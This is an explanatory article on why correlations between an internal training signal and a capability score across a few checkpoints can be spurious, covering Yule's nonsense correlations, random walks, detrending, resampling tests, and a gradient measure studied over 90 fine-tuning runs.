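# Validating internal capability monitors when only a handful of training checkpoints exist

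## What it means to validate a monitor from a few checkpoints

A developmental monitor is a quantity that researchers compute from a neural network's internals during training, hoping it will show a capability forming. The capability might be arithmetic in a language model, or something its developers would want to know about early, such as skill at finding security flaws. Test scores show a capability once it exists, but the internals may change sooner or in ways the tests miss. Validating a proposed monitor means finding out whether it detects either kind of change. This is difficult largely because the only evidence is often a correlation across a few checkpoints (saved copies of one model), which rules out few other explanations.

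Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. A run is one complete training of one model. Each run has its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and its own random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the data. The training software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers can load a checkpoint later to examine the model as it was at that point in training.

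Researchers can measure a capability score and an internal signal at each checkpoint. A capability score describes behaviour, such as the share of addition problems the model gets right. An internal signal comes from the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers as the model processes an input) or the gradients (the directions in which training would next push the weights). In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) uses a signal called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's activations effectively occupy while it works on a given task. Billa dates the acquisition of a capability to the first training step at which accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three consecutive checkpoints.

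### Why checkpoints are few

Storage is part of the reason few checkpoints exist. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a full checkpoint of a model with 175 billion weights at 2.3 terabytes, and the time to write it to a fast drive at about 11 minutes, or 25 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. Most of the checkpoint's size is the optimizer's state, a running record that training needs to resume. The weights alone, at two bytes each, would take up about 0.35 terabytes. Peng and colleagues note that researchers save less often because of the delay, typically every few hundred steps. These checkpoints are meant for restarting a run after a hardware failure, so they can be deleted once newer ones are safely stored.

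Outside researchers depend on the checkpoints a developer releases. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted the checkpoints for the least well-documented model in each language-model family then in common use. GPT-2 and T5 had one each, OPT two, BLOOM eight and GPT-Neo thirty. Their own suite, Pythia, has 154 for each of 16 models: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Storing full checkpoints on the same schedule for a model with 175 billion weights would take roughly 350 terabytes.

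Several later suites have fewer checkpoints early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models learn to turn their internal states into words, needed checkpoints from before and after step 1,000 and lists the suites that lack them. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, and Olmo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000. If a capability forms inside such a gap, the released checkpoints can show that it formed but not the order in which its parts developed.

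Measurement also takes computation, so studies rarely use every available checkpoint. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used seven evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints for most of its experiments because using all of them would have taken too much computation. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, and the work took about 240 hours on a machine with two A100 processors. Computation time depends heavily on the signal. On a model with 405,000 weights, Billa needed about one second per checkpoint for RankMe and about 85 seconds for a measure of how varied the gradients are. Billa ran the gradient measure at all 206 checkpoints of that model, but at only 37 checkpoints of a model with 85 million weights. Signals that need only the saved weights allow denser coverage. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured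 Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, evaluated theirs at 123 points along each Pythia run.

### Four claims behind one word

The claim that an internal signal "tracks" a capability can mean four different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the signal and the score move together across the checkpoints of a run, with the signal reliably high or reliably low when the score is high. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an association of this kind within each of 90 runs. Such a signal can stand in for a resource-intensive test at checkpoints where nobody ran the test, and it can help researchers find a part of the network worth studying. It gives no early warning, because it changes at the same time as the score.

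A monitor can warn of a capability only if its signal comes first. Billa calls a measure a precursor if its characteristic transition happens before the model acquires the task, and the training in between is the lead time. A developer could use that time to run extra tests, tighten security around the weights or decide whether to pause. But coming first isn't enough to make a measure useful, because any event that always happens early in training will precede every ability that always appears late. In Billa's runs, the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, ended at step 1,000. That was well before any of the six models could multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit one, but the end of warm-up would not be a sensible precursor of multiplication.

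A developer with a new run under way needs something stronger, a rule that forecasts when a capability will appear. The rule has to be complete before the run begins. It also has to give roughly the right date on held-out runs, which weren't used to choose or fit it, and give no date on negative runs, in which the capability never appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, adds that a rule can rank runs perfectly from earliest acquisition to latest and still be useless as a forecast, because it only detects each event as it happens. Evaluations should therefore report ranking skill and lead time separately. Howe also points out that public suites contain one run for each configuration, so they cannot show whether a signal explains why one run acquires a capability sooner than another that differs only in its seed.

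The remaining claim is causal, that changing the signal changes the capability. If it holds, a developer might be able to delay or prevent a capability by changing the signal. Only an intervention can test this directly. Xun intervened by shifting a model's activations along the direction that a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, uses to predict a target variable. The probe could predict the variable from step 1,000 onwards in every model, but shifts along its direction seldom changed the model's answers more than random shifts of the same size did. This suggests that a representation may be good enough to monitor long before it is useful for steering.

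The four claims cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A signal that spikes once and then falls back might forecast acquisition very well but correlate poorly with the score over the whole run. A cause that takes effect immediately gives no lead time for a forecast.

### Correlation on eight invented checkpoints

With only a few checkpoints, the easiest claim to support seems to be that the internal signal and the capability score move together, which is usually measured with a correlation coefficient. The following invented data represent one run with eight evenly spaced checkpoints, with the internal signal in arbitrary units and the capability score in per cent.

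| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 10 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Capability score | 11 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 31 | 34 | 39 | 46 |

Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely the paired values fall on a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). To compute it, take each value's distance from the mean of its own series. The signal's mean is 21.5 and the score's is 27.5, so the first checkpoint has distances of −11.5 and −16.5. Multiply the two distances at each checkpoint and add up the eight products, which gives 630. Then square the distances and add them separately for each series, which gives 382 for the signal and 1,058 for the score. The correlation is the sum of products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied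 together:

r = 630 / √(382 × 1,058) = 0.991

Because it uses the raw values of both series, this is a level correlation.

Spearman's correlation, written ρ (rho), ignores the sizes of the values and compares their order. Replace every value by its rank within its own series, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and let d be the difference between the two ranks at each checkpoint. If there are no ties, then

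ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. In the example both series rise at every checkpoint, so their ranks agree everywhere, every d is zero and ρ is exactly 1. The same would be true of any two series that never fall or stand still. The electricity bill for the run would score a perfect 1 against the capability, as would the size of the log file. Pearson's r has a little more room to differ, but when two series both climb at a fairly steady pace it will be high almost regardless of what they measure.

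Papers usually report a p-value next to a correlation. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated assumption of "no relation" were true. A small p-value means the data would be surprising under that assumption. It is not the probability that the two quantities are unrelated, and it does not show which of them, if either, causes the other.

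The calculation depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated from them. A straight line has a height and a slope, so a correlation over eight checkpoints has six degrees of freedom. Each additional variable that an analysis controls for uses up one more. One test in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) starts with ten checkpoints and controls for two extra variables, which also leaves six. With so few degrees of freedom, a single odd checkpoint can change the result considerably.

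For the example, the standard test converts r into a statistic called t:

t = r × √(6 / (1 − r²)) ≈ 18.1

With six degrees of freedom, the textbook probability of a value that far from zero in either direction is about 2 in a million. This would be overwhelming evidence if the eight observations were independent, but they aren't, because each checkpoint is a continuation of the one before it.

### Whether prediction is enough

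A defender of the signal might argue that a monitor only needs to predict, so it doesn't have to establish independence or causation. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but sailors were right to heed it. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives this position some support from statistics. Explaining and predicting are separate goals that affect how one builds a model, and researchers often conflate them by assuming that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. A developer who only wants a warning can reasonably leave the mechanism for later.

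A monitor therefore does not need a causal explanation, but a high correlation still does not validate it, because the training step counter passes the same test. The counter rises alongside any capability that rises during training. If the eight checkpoints are numbered from 1 to 8, those numbers correlate with the capability score at a Pearson's r of 0.996, slightly higher than the signal's, and Spearman's ρ is again 1. The counter needs no extra measurement or access to the model's internals, but it is a poor monitor because it reads the same at step 50,000 whether the run is about to acquire the capability or never will. A level correlation within one run cannot reveal this defect in the counter, so it cannot show that the signal is free of the same defect.

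A count of training tokens (words or pieces of words) is a serious alternative to an internal monitor for dating when a capability appears. Howe examined five Pythia models and found that the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared in all of them at the same released checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens of training. Someone who had seen one of those runs could have dated the event in the other four from the token count alone.

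Benchmark design can further favor the step counter in this comparison. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) trained five models to select Finnish-language tasks for *FIN-bench-v2*, looking for tasks on which scores rose steadily with training. They required, among other things, a Spearman correlation of at least 0.5 between score and training step. *MaP* (2025) uses a related rank correlation with the training step to judge how stable an evaluation is. This is sensible for comparing models during training, since a score that varies randomly is a poor guide. But anyone who validates a monitor against such tasks is using capability scores chosen partly because they agree with the step counter. Scores still don't always climb smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint, and *MaP* shows some of them dropping and surging late in training. A monitor could track these departures from the trend better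 than the step counter does, which is why the trend should be removed before comparing the monitor's readings with the capability scores.

At least two explanations fit all eight pairs of numbers in the invented run's table, and therefore their r of 0.991. The signal might measure the growth of a circuit that does the task, in which case the score rises because the circuit improves. Or it might measure the general growth of the weights, which would have happened in much the same way even if the model had never learned the task.

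## Why unrelated series correlate: Yule's random walks

In both of these explanations, the signal and the score are connected, if only because training changes them both. But two unrelated series can also correlate strongly if each changes gradually.

Yule (1926), *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gives the classic example. The paper compares the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the standardized death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the 46 years, and their correlation was 0.9512. Under the ordinary test, if the true correlation were zero, the standard error (the typical size of a chance correlation) would be 1/√46, or about 0.147. The observed correlation was 6.45 times as large, and Yule put the odds against such a result at many millions to one.

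Yule argued that time itself causes nothing and that the correlation was a fluke that would disappear over a much longer record. He rejected the explanation, which he attributed to an imaginary enthusiast, that the spread of scientific thinking might have kept couples out of church while the progress of science kept people alive. If the correlation was a fluke, the formula behind those odds had to be badly wrong.

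The formula assumes that all observations come from the same distribution and are independent of one another. Neither assumption holds for the marriages or the deaths, because high values cluster in the early years and each year's figure is close to the previous one. Spanos (2016), in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, calls this statistical misspecification. On that view there is no striking correlation to explain, because its significance came from a model whose assumptions were false. A series of checkpoints violates the same assumptions.

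### Samples of ten

To find out how badly the formula could fail, Yule made his own unrelated series by hand. He removed the court cards from two packs, counted black cards as positive, red cards as negative and tens as zero, and shuffled thoroughly after every draw so that the draws were independent. Their running total was a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. He also built a smoother kind of series, in which each change was the sum of eleven consecutive draws. Neighbouring changes shared ten draws, so a rise was usually followed by another rise.

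Yule calculated 600 correlations between unrelated ten-point samples for each kind of series. For the random walks, he eventually switched to drawing numbered counters from a bag, so that every pair of samples was new. The table gives the share of correlations whose absolute value exceeded each threshold.

| Kind of series | Beyond 0.6 | Beyond 0.7 | Beyond 0.8 | Beyond 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
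| Independent values | 6% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| Random walks | 32% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| Smooth series | 78% | 70% | 58% | 37% |

With ten observations, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if its absolute value exceeds 0.632. Correlations between the series of independent values exceeded this threshold about 5% of the time, as expected. The rate was between 21% and 32% for random walks and at least 70% for the smooth series. For the smooth series, correlations near 1 and −1 were the most common, and correlations near zero were among the rarest.

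These series correlate because short samples of them tend to slope. Suppose the first of ten independent values lies well above the sample's mean. The other nine must average below the mean, but they all have the same expected value, so there is no expected slope among them. In a ten-value sample of a random walk, by contrast, if the first value is 1,000 units above the mean, the second will on average be 684 above it, the fifth 53 below and the tenth 579 below. Two sloping samples correlate positively if they slope in the same direction and negatively if they slope in opposite directions, whatever produced them.

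Yule concluded that correlations between random walks scatter much more widely than the formula allows but, unlike those between smooth series, do not definitely tend to mislead. This fairly lenient judgement was reasonable for walks of ten points, but the test does much worse on longer ones.

### More observations, more false alarms

Economists met the same problem in regressions. A regression fits a line that predicts one series from another, and its t statistic is the line's slope divided by the slope's standard error. With a single predictor, this is the same t calculated from r in the previous section. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 points long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The slope was significant by the usual 5% test in about three-quarters of the pairs. The absolute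 value of t averaged 4.5, compared with about 0.8 under the textbook distribution. They estimated that t would have to reach 11.2, instead of roughly 2, for the slope to be significant at the 5% level.

Granger and Newbold ran a second set of simulations to test some obvious remedies. Including more variables raised the false alarm rate from 76% with one unrelated random walk as the predictor to 96% with five. Adding independent noise to every value of the walks, much as an imprecise measurement would, only reduced the rate for one predictor to 64%. Using the change from each point to the next instead of the levels reduced the rate for random walks to 8%. They recommended that economists fit their models to both levels and changes and interpret the two sets of results together.

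In 1986 Phillips, in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, supplied the theory. For independent random walks the t statistic has no limiting distribution. It keeps growing as the series get longer. The formula for t shows why:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

Suppose two unrelated random walks correlate at r = 0.5. With 8 points, t is 1.4, which is unremarkable. With the same r, t is 4 for 50 points and 26 for 2,000, because t grows roughly with the square root of the number of points. If the observations were independent, r would typically shrink towards zero at the same rate, so t would stay about the same size. The r between random walks doesn't shrink this way, so t grows without limit as points are added.

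Measuring more checkpoints from the same run therefore doesn't protect against spurious correlation. If a researcher responds to doubts about eight checkpoints by measuring 200 and running the same test on the levels, the p-value will probably be far smaller, but the evidence of a link will be no better. Denser checkpoints help only if the analysis also changes, for example by comparing short-term movements.

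McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, objects that a careful researcher would never stop at such a regression, because its errors are obviously autocorrelated, meaning that each one resembles the one before. Granger and Newbold had already pointed to this warning sign. The usual check is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated and approaches 0 when they are nearly identical. It averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's simulations with one predictor. McCallum simulated several typical cases and found that correcting for autocorrelation brought false alarms back to about the expected rate. The objection is a good one for economists with decades of quarterly figures, but a researcher with eight checkpoints would have to estimate the autocorrelation from the same eight errors, which would use up another degree of freedom and give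 a very rough estimate.

The econometrician David Hendry (2008) recalls in *Cointegration Analysis* that in 1980 he deliberately produced a nonsense regression, in which cumulative rainfall explained British price inflation better than the money stock did. He wanted to show that he understood the problem well enough to create it. Cumulative rainfall works because a running total of rain can never fall. Some internal measures of a neural network can never fall either, such as the total distance its weights have travelled since the start of training, so they will correlate with any capability that improves steadily.

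### Why the correlation does not settle at zero

With independent observations, a chance correlation fades as the data accumulate because each new pair of values is fresh evidence. A new value in a random walk adds much less evidence because it mostly repeats the one before it. Every step remains in all later values, so an unusually large step near the start raises or lowers most of the series.

It is possible to work out how much fresh evidence there is. Subtract the mean from a long random walk and split what is left into waves. The slowest wave makes half a cycle over the whole series, so it is a single smooth rise or fall. The next makes one full cycle, the next one and a half, and so on. Call the random size of the kth wave a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on in one walk, and b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on in the other. If the walks are independent, these are all independent draws from the same normal distribution,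 and for long walks the correlation becomes

r = Σ(aₖbₖ / k²) / √( Σ(aₖ² / k²) × Σ(bₖ² / k²) )

Dividing by k² gives the slowest wave 61% of a walk's expected variation, the second 15% and the third 7%, so the sign and size of r depend mostly on a₁ and b₁. If both walks happen to drift in the same direction, r will probably be large and positive, and if they drift in opposite directions, large and negative. The length of the series does not appear in the formula, and observing the walks more often or for longer only adds faster waves with weights close to zero. In a series of independent values, every wave has the same weight, so thousands of unrelated products aₖbₖ cancel out and r goes to zero.

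Mathematicians did not find the exact variance of r until 2017, when Ernst, Shepp and Wyner derived a formula for it in the limit of long walks in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*. The variance is about 0.241, so the standard deviation is about 0.49, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their simulation of walks with 10,000 points, the middle 95% of correlations ranged from −0.83 to 0.83. They prefer to call such correlations "volatile" and reserve "spurious" for cases in which a third series drives the other two.

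These results are for long series, but a similar calculation works for short ones. With eight points and normally distributed steps, the slowest wave has 63% of the expected variation, and the standard deviation of r is about 0.53, compared with 0.38 for eight independent pairs of values. Yule's counters gave a similar standard deviation, 0.513, at ten points. So r varies slightly more at eight checkpoints than in the long-series limit, but false alarms are rarer because a test on eight observations requires a correlation beyond 0.707.

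A series doesn't have to be an exact random walk to cause trouble. In what statisticians call an autoregressive series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus a random step, so shocks gradually die away. Ernst and Huang (2025), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1)*, confirm that the correlation between two independent series of this kind does go to zero, and work out how quickly its distribution approaches the normal curve. The standard test can still fail. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found false relationships between such series at every sample size they tried. The correlation shrinks, but the test understates how large it will be on the way. Granger and Newbold cite an approximation for its variance:

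variance of r ≈ (1/n) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)

where φ is the fraction that carries over from one value to the next. With n = 20 and φ = 0.9 this is about 0.47, against 0.05 for independent values. With n = 8 it gives 1.19, which is impossible for a correlation, so the approximation has broken down. Eight checkpoints are too few for the difference between slowly fading shocks and permanent ones to matter much.

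### Ranks and distance correlation

Random walks spread out over time, and using ranks instead of raw values does not stop independent walks from appearing correlated. Xie and Zhu (2026) proved this in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* for two rank measures, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ (tau). Across all pairs of checkpoints, τ is the share in which the two series moved in the same direction from one checkpoint to the other, minus the share in which they didn't.

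The limiting variance is about 0.222 for Spearman's ρ, only a little below the 0.241 for Pearson's r. It is about 0.108 for Kendall's τ, but this is not a real improvement, because τ tends to be smaller than ρ on any data. Even for independent observations, the variance of τ is a little under half that of ρ, and the test for τ already allows for this. With walks of 2,000 points, where any ρ above 0.044 in absolute value counts as significant, the usual 5% tests rejected independence in about 94% of unrelated pairs for both ρ and τ.

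A test can allow for random walks by using a higher threshold. Xie and Zhu found that ρ must be beyond 0.813, and τ beyond 0.597, to bring the false alarm rate down to 5%. The same thresholds worked when the steps were lopsided or sometimes extreme. They aren't exact for eight checkpoints, because the shortest simulated walks had 100 points. The corrected tests can also miss real connections. Xie and Zhu constructed a pair of walks in which the square of each step in one completely determines the matching step in the other, and the tests detect this link no more often than they raise false alarms.

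A companion paper, *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026), tested distance correlation, which is sensitive to relationships of any shape. It compares how far apart each pair of checkpoints is in one series with how far apart the same pair is in the other. It suits ordinary independent sampling because its true value is zero only if the two quantities are independent. Between unrelated random walks, it averaged about 0.5 at every length from 50 to 5,000 points, while between the independent steps of those walks, the average fell from 0.244 to 0.025 over the same range. Points close together in time have similar values in both walks, so the two sets of distances resemble each other even though the walks are unrelated.

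### Shuffling and resampling checkpoints

Researchers who distrust textbook formulas often use a permutation test. They shuffle the capability scores among the checkpoints many times, recalculating the correlation with the signal each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't require normally distributed data, but it does require every ordering of the scores to be equally likely if there is no link. That is plainly false for a training run. A shuffled run might go from 11% to 46%, back to 19% and then up to 39%, which no real run of that model would do.

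The eight scores in the previous section's invented run have 40,320 possible orderings. Only one gives a Spearman correlation of 1 with the signal, and only one gives −1, so the two-sided p-value is 2 in 40,320, or about 0.00005. Any two series that both rise at every one of eight checkpoints get this same p-value.

Zhu and Xie measured how often a permutation test using distance correlation wrongly rejects independence between random walks. At the 5% level, the test rejected independence in 94% of 300 unrelated pairs of 100-point walks, and in all pairs when the walks had 500 or 2,000 points. When applied to the walks' independent steps, where shuffling is valid, it rejected independence in about 5% of pairs.

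The bootstrap fails for a related reason. It draws checkpoints from the run at random, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation for each sample. The spread of these correlations is meant to show how uncertain the original one is. But if signal and score both drifted upwards during the run, nearly every sample will contain the same drift, and the correlations will all be high. Xie and Zhu show that bootstrap tests of this kind, and the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, wrongly find a correlation between unrelated random walks with a probability that approaches 1 as the series get longer.

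These methods estimate how r would vary if someone had picked other moments from the same run, but the uncertainty that matters is how r would vary if the run itself had gone differently. Across thousands of pairs of independent walks, the correlation between their values at step 500 would be close to zero. The correlation over time within a single pair need not be small. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, proposes calling the first the population correlation and the second the empirical correlation.

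Zhu and Xie do not rule out forms of resampling that keep stretches of consecutive observations together. With eight checkpoints, however, these methods would have little to resample, because there would be only two or three stretches long enough to preserve the drift.

### Random drift or a steady trend

So far the unrelated series have had no preferred direction. A random walk with steps that average zero may rise for a long time, but if repeated it could just as easily fall. This random drift differs from a deterministic trend, which is a fixed function of time and would be the same in every repetition. Two deterministic trends can correlate strongly with no randomness involved.

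The checkpoint numbers 1 to 8 correlate with their own squares at 0.976. Curves with quite different shapes can also correlate strongly. The logarithm of the checkpoint number rises quickly and then flattens, while the square starts slowly and accelerates, yet the two correlate at 0.88 over eight checkpoints. Yule made the same point with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is almost always close to 1 or −1.

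Many series contain a trend and random wandering. If the steps of a random walk have a small nonzero average, the trend grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part typically grows only with its square root. The trend eventually dominates, and the correlation between two such walks approaches 1 or −1 instead of remaining scattered.

In the invented run, the trend dominates from the start. The signal rises by an average of 3 units per checkpoint, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Over seven steps, the average rise adds up to 21 units, while independent variation of that size would typically add up to about 2. The capability score gains 35 points from its average rise, compared with about 4 from variation. Two random walks without a trend would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Each has a 1 in 128 chance of rising at all seven steps, so the chance that both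 do is 1 in 16,384. A correlation of 0.991 would also be unusual, since only 3% of pairs of ten-point walks had correlations beyond 0.9.

Real training curves probably resemble steady trends while a capability is improving. The optimizer pushes the model's errors down, and the developer sets the learning-rate schedule before the run begins. Different runs can also follow similar timetables, as the five Pythia models in Howe's comparison did. Random drift is more plausible once a score has levelled off, when the order of the training data may matter more than any general improvement. The late drops and surges in *MaP* could be random drift. Even then, a capability score cannot follow a true random walk for long, because it has to stay between 0 and 100%. Successive changes may also resemble each other, which would make the curves more like the smooth series that gave Yule his most misleading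 correlations.

If random drift produced the correlation between a signal and a score, training the model again with other seeds should reveal this, since r would be positive in some runs and negative in others. Retraining would not expose a shared trend, because the correlation would be high in every run and each repetition would seem to confirm the monitor.

It also limits what we can conclude from a corrected test. The invented run has a ρ of 1, well above the 0.813 threshold. At most this shows that the two series are not independent walks without a trend, which was already clear because both rise at every step. Removing the trend first, as the previous section recommended, requires deciding what kind of trend the series has. One mistake is to fit a deterministic trend to series that are really random walks. Phillips and Durlauf (1988) call this spurious detrending and analyse its effects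 on regression estimates and tests in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*.

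## Removing the time trend: a gradient measure in 90 fine-tuning runs

The simplest trend to remove is a straight line. In the invented run, the best-fitting line for the signal rises by 3 units per checkpoint, from 11 to 32. The line for the capability score rises by 5 percentage points per checkpoint, from 10 to 45. Detrending means subtracting each line from its series, which leaves the residuals.

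| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal residual | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Score residual | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Correlating the residuals involves multiplying each pair and adding up the products. The two end pairs contribute −1 each, the two middle pairs 1 each, and the others 0. The sum is 0, so the correlation is 0.

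First differences, the changes from one checkpoint to the next, lead to the same result. The signal changes by 4, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 3, and the score by 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5 and 7, an average of 5. Subtracting those averages leaves 1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and −1 for the signal and −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0 and 2 for the score. The products of each pair also add up to 0.

Statisticians call the correlation between two sets of residuals a partial correlation. The control doesn't have to be time. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same procedure to control for the layer of the model or the dataset. With a single control t, there is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations:

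partial r = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

In the invented run, the signal correlates with the checkpoint number at 0.995 and the score at 0.996. The product of these two correlations is 0.991, which equals the level correlation between the signal and the score. Two otherwise unrelated series that tracked the checkpoint number this closely would show the same correlation.

Real runs are less clear-cut. Li and colleagues removed several kinds of trend from the same 90 runs, so we can see how much each removal weakens a strong correlation.

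### How differently examples pull on the weights

Li and colleagues study fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on a specific task after its main training. Accuracy on the training data often keeps rising after accuracy on separate validation data levels off, and they call this difference the accuracy gap. They propose that early updates rely on features that many examples share, which also help with new examples, while later updates rely on features peculiar to a few training examples. If so, the gradients of different examples should become less alike as the gap grows.

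To measure this, they choose 128 training examples, called probes, and a set of weights in the last few layers. At every checkpoint they compute each probe's gradient, which shows how strongly that example would push on each weight. They ignore the signs and divide by the total, so that each probe has a set of shares adding up to 1. The measure is the average squared distance between a probe's shares and the mean shares:

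D = (1/N) Σ ‖qᵢ − q̄‖²

where N is the number of probes, qᵢ is the list of shares for probe i and q̄ is the mean of those lists. Suppose there are only two weights and two probes. A gradient of (3, −1) gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and a gradient of (10, 30) gives 0.25 and 0.75. The mean is 0.5 for each weight, both probes are at a squared distance of 0.125 from it, and D is 0.125. If the second gradient were (−30, 10), the shares would match and D would be 0, even though the gradients differ in size and sign.

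The accuracy gap widens when a model improves more on its training examples than on new ones. It is not a capability, but it raises the same statistical problem as a capability monitor, because an internal measure and a behavioural one both change over a single run. The internal measure therefore has to outperform a simple count of training progress. Here that count is the number of epochs completed (passes through the training data), which correlated with the accuracy gap at 0.691 on average.

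The 90 runs come from three language models, RoBERTa-base, DeBERTa-v3-base and Qwen3-1.7B, each fine-tuned on six tasks with five seeds per task. Each run lasted ten epochs and had 20 to 22 checkpoints. Li and colleagues chose the number of layers to monitor by finding which number gave the strongest association with the gap on one task, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. This could have made the measure look better than it is, but the effect seems small. Without the BoolQ runs, the mean level correlation falls only from 0.841 to 0.825, and the correlation is still positive in all 75 remaining runs.

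### Five correlations from the same runs

The table gives the average correlation between D and the accuracy gap. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation within each run and then averaged the results, so differences between runs don't affect it.

| Values compared | Mean r | Positive runs (of 90) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.841 | 90 | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.770 |
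| Linear trend removed | 0.772 | 89 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.715 |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.468 | 82 | 0.524 | 0.559 | 0.323 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.435 | 79 | 0.475 | 0.521 | 0.308 |
| One-epoch changes | 0.587 | 85 | 0.644 | 0.596 | 0.522 |

Removing a straight line makes little difference, which can easily happen when time explains only part of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies the same correction to the benchmark scores of 19 models, with release date as the measure of time. Release date explains 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark, and the mean correlation between benchmarks falls only from 0.82 to 0.71. In the invented run, by contrast, the lines explain about 99% of the variance in both series, so almost no variation is left to correlate.

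Linear detrending also leaves in any curvature that the two series share. If both rise quickly and then flatten, each will be below its fitted line at the ends and above it in the middle. Both sets of residuals will then form an arch and correlate strongly with each other. Over eight checkpoints, for example, linear detrending raises the correlation between the logarithm and the square root of the checkpoint number from 0.988 to 0.996.

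*Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) has the same limitation in its analysis of a gradient-based score for an image-generating model. The score remains a significant predictor of the model's loss when training step is added to the regression. But this has the same effect on the score's coefficient as removing a straight-line trend from both the score and the loss, so an arch-shaped trend shared by the two could still produce this result.

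A quadratic trend adds the square of time to the line, which lets the fitted curve bend. A logarithmic trend is steep at first and then flattens. Li and colleagues note that both trends absorb the flattening in their curves. The fall from 0.772 to 0.468 or 0.435 suggests that shared flattening accounted for much of what remained after the linear trend was removed.

A quadratic still can't remove every shared curve. A parabola that flattens must eventually turn back down, while a learning curve may stay flat, so fitting one to the other leaves a pattern in both sets of residuals. The logarithm and square root still correlate at more than 0.99 after quadratic detrending, but those two curves contain no noise. In real data the leftover pattern would be small compared with the random variation, so it probably explains less of the 0.468 than the arches explain of the 0.772.

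The correlation between changes tests whether the measure and the gap jump at the same moments, but it is less strict than it looks because differencing fully removes only a straight-line trend. A straight line becomes a constant change, which a correlation ignores. A curve that rises quickly and then flattens has large changes early and small ones late, so if both series slow down in this way, their changes will correlate. For example, the first differences of the logarithm and the square root have a correlation of 0.993. This may be why the figure for one-epoch changes, 0.587, is higher than the figures for the two curved trends.

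When Li and colleagues smoothed both series before computing the changes, the mean correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.774. Smoothing should have weakened a link that was mainly in quick fluctuations, so the link must be mostly in slower movements. That fits their account, but it also fits a shared slowdown. Their one-epoch changes also overlap, because the checkpoints are only about half an epoch apart. Each change therefore shares about half its training with the next, much as neighbouring changes in Yule's smooth series shared most of their card draws.

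One remedy is to control the changes for a quantity that also shrinks as learning slows. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines both levels and changes between adjacent checkpoints. It controls the levels for training step and the model's loss, and the changes for the differences in step and loss. When checkpoints are evenly spaced, the difference in step is constant, so controlling for it removes nothing. The difference in loss is more useful because it does shrink as learning slows.

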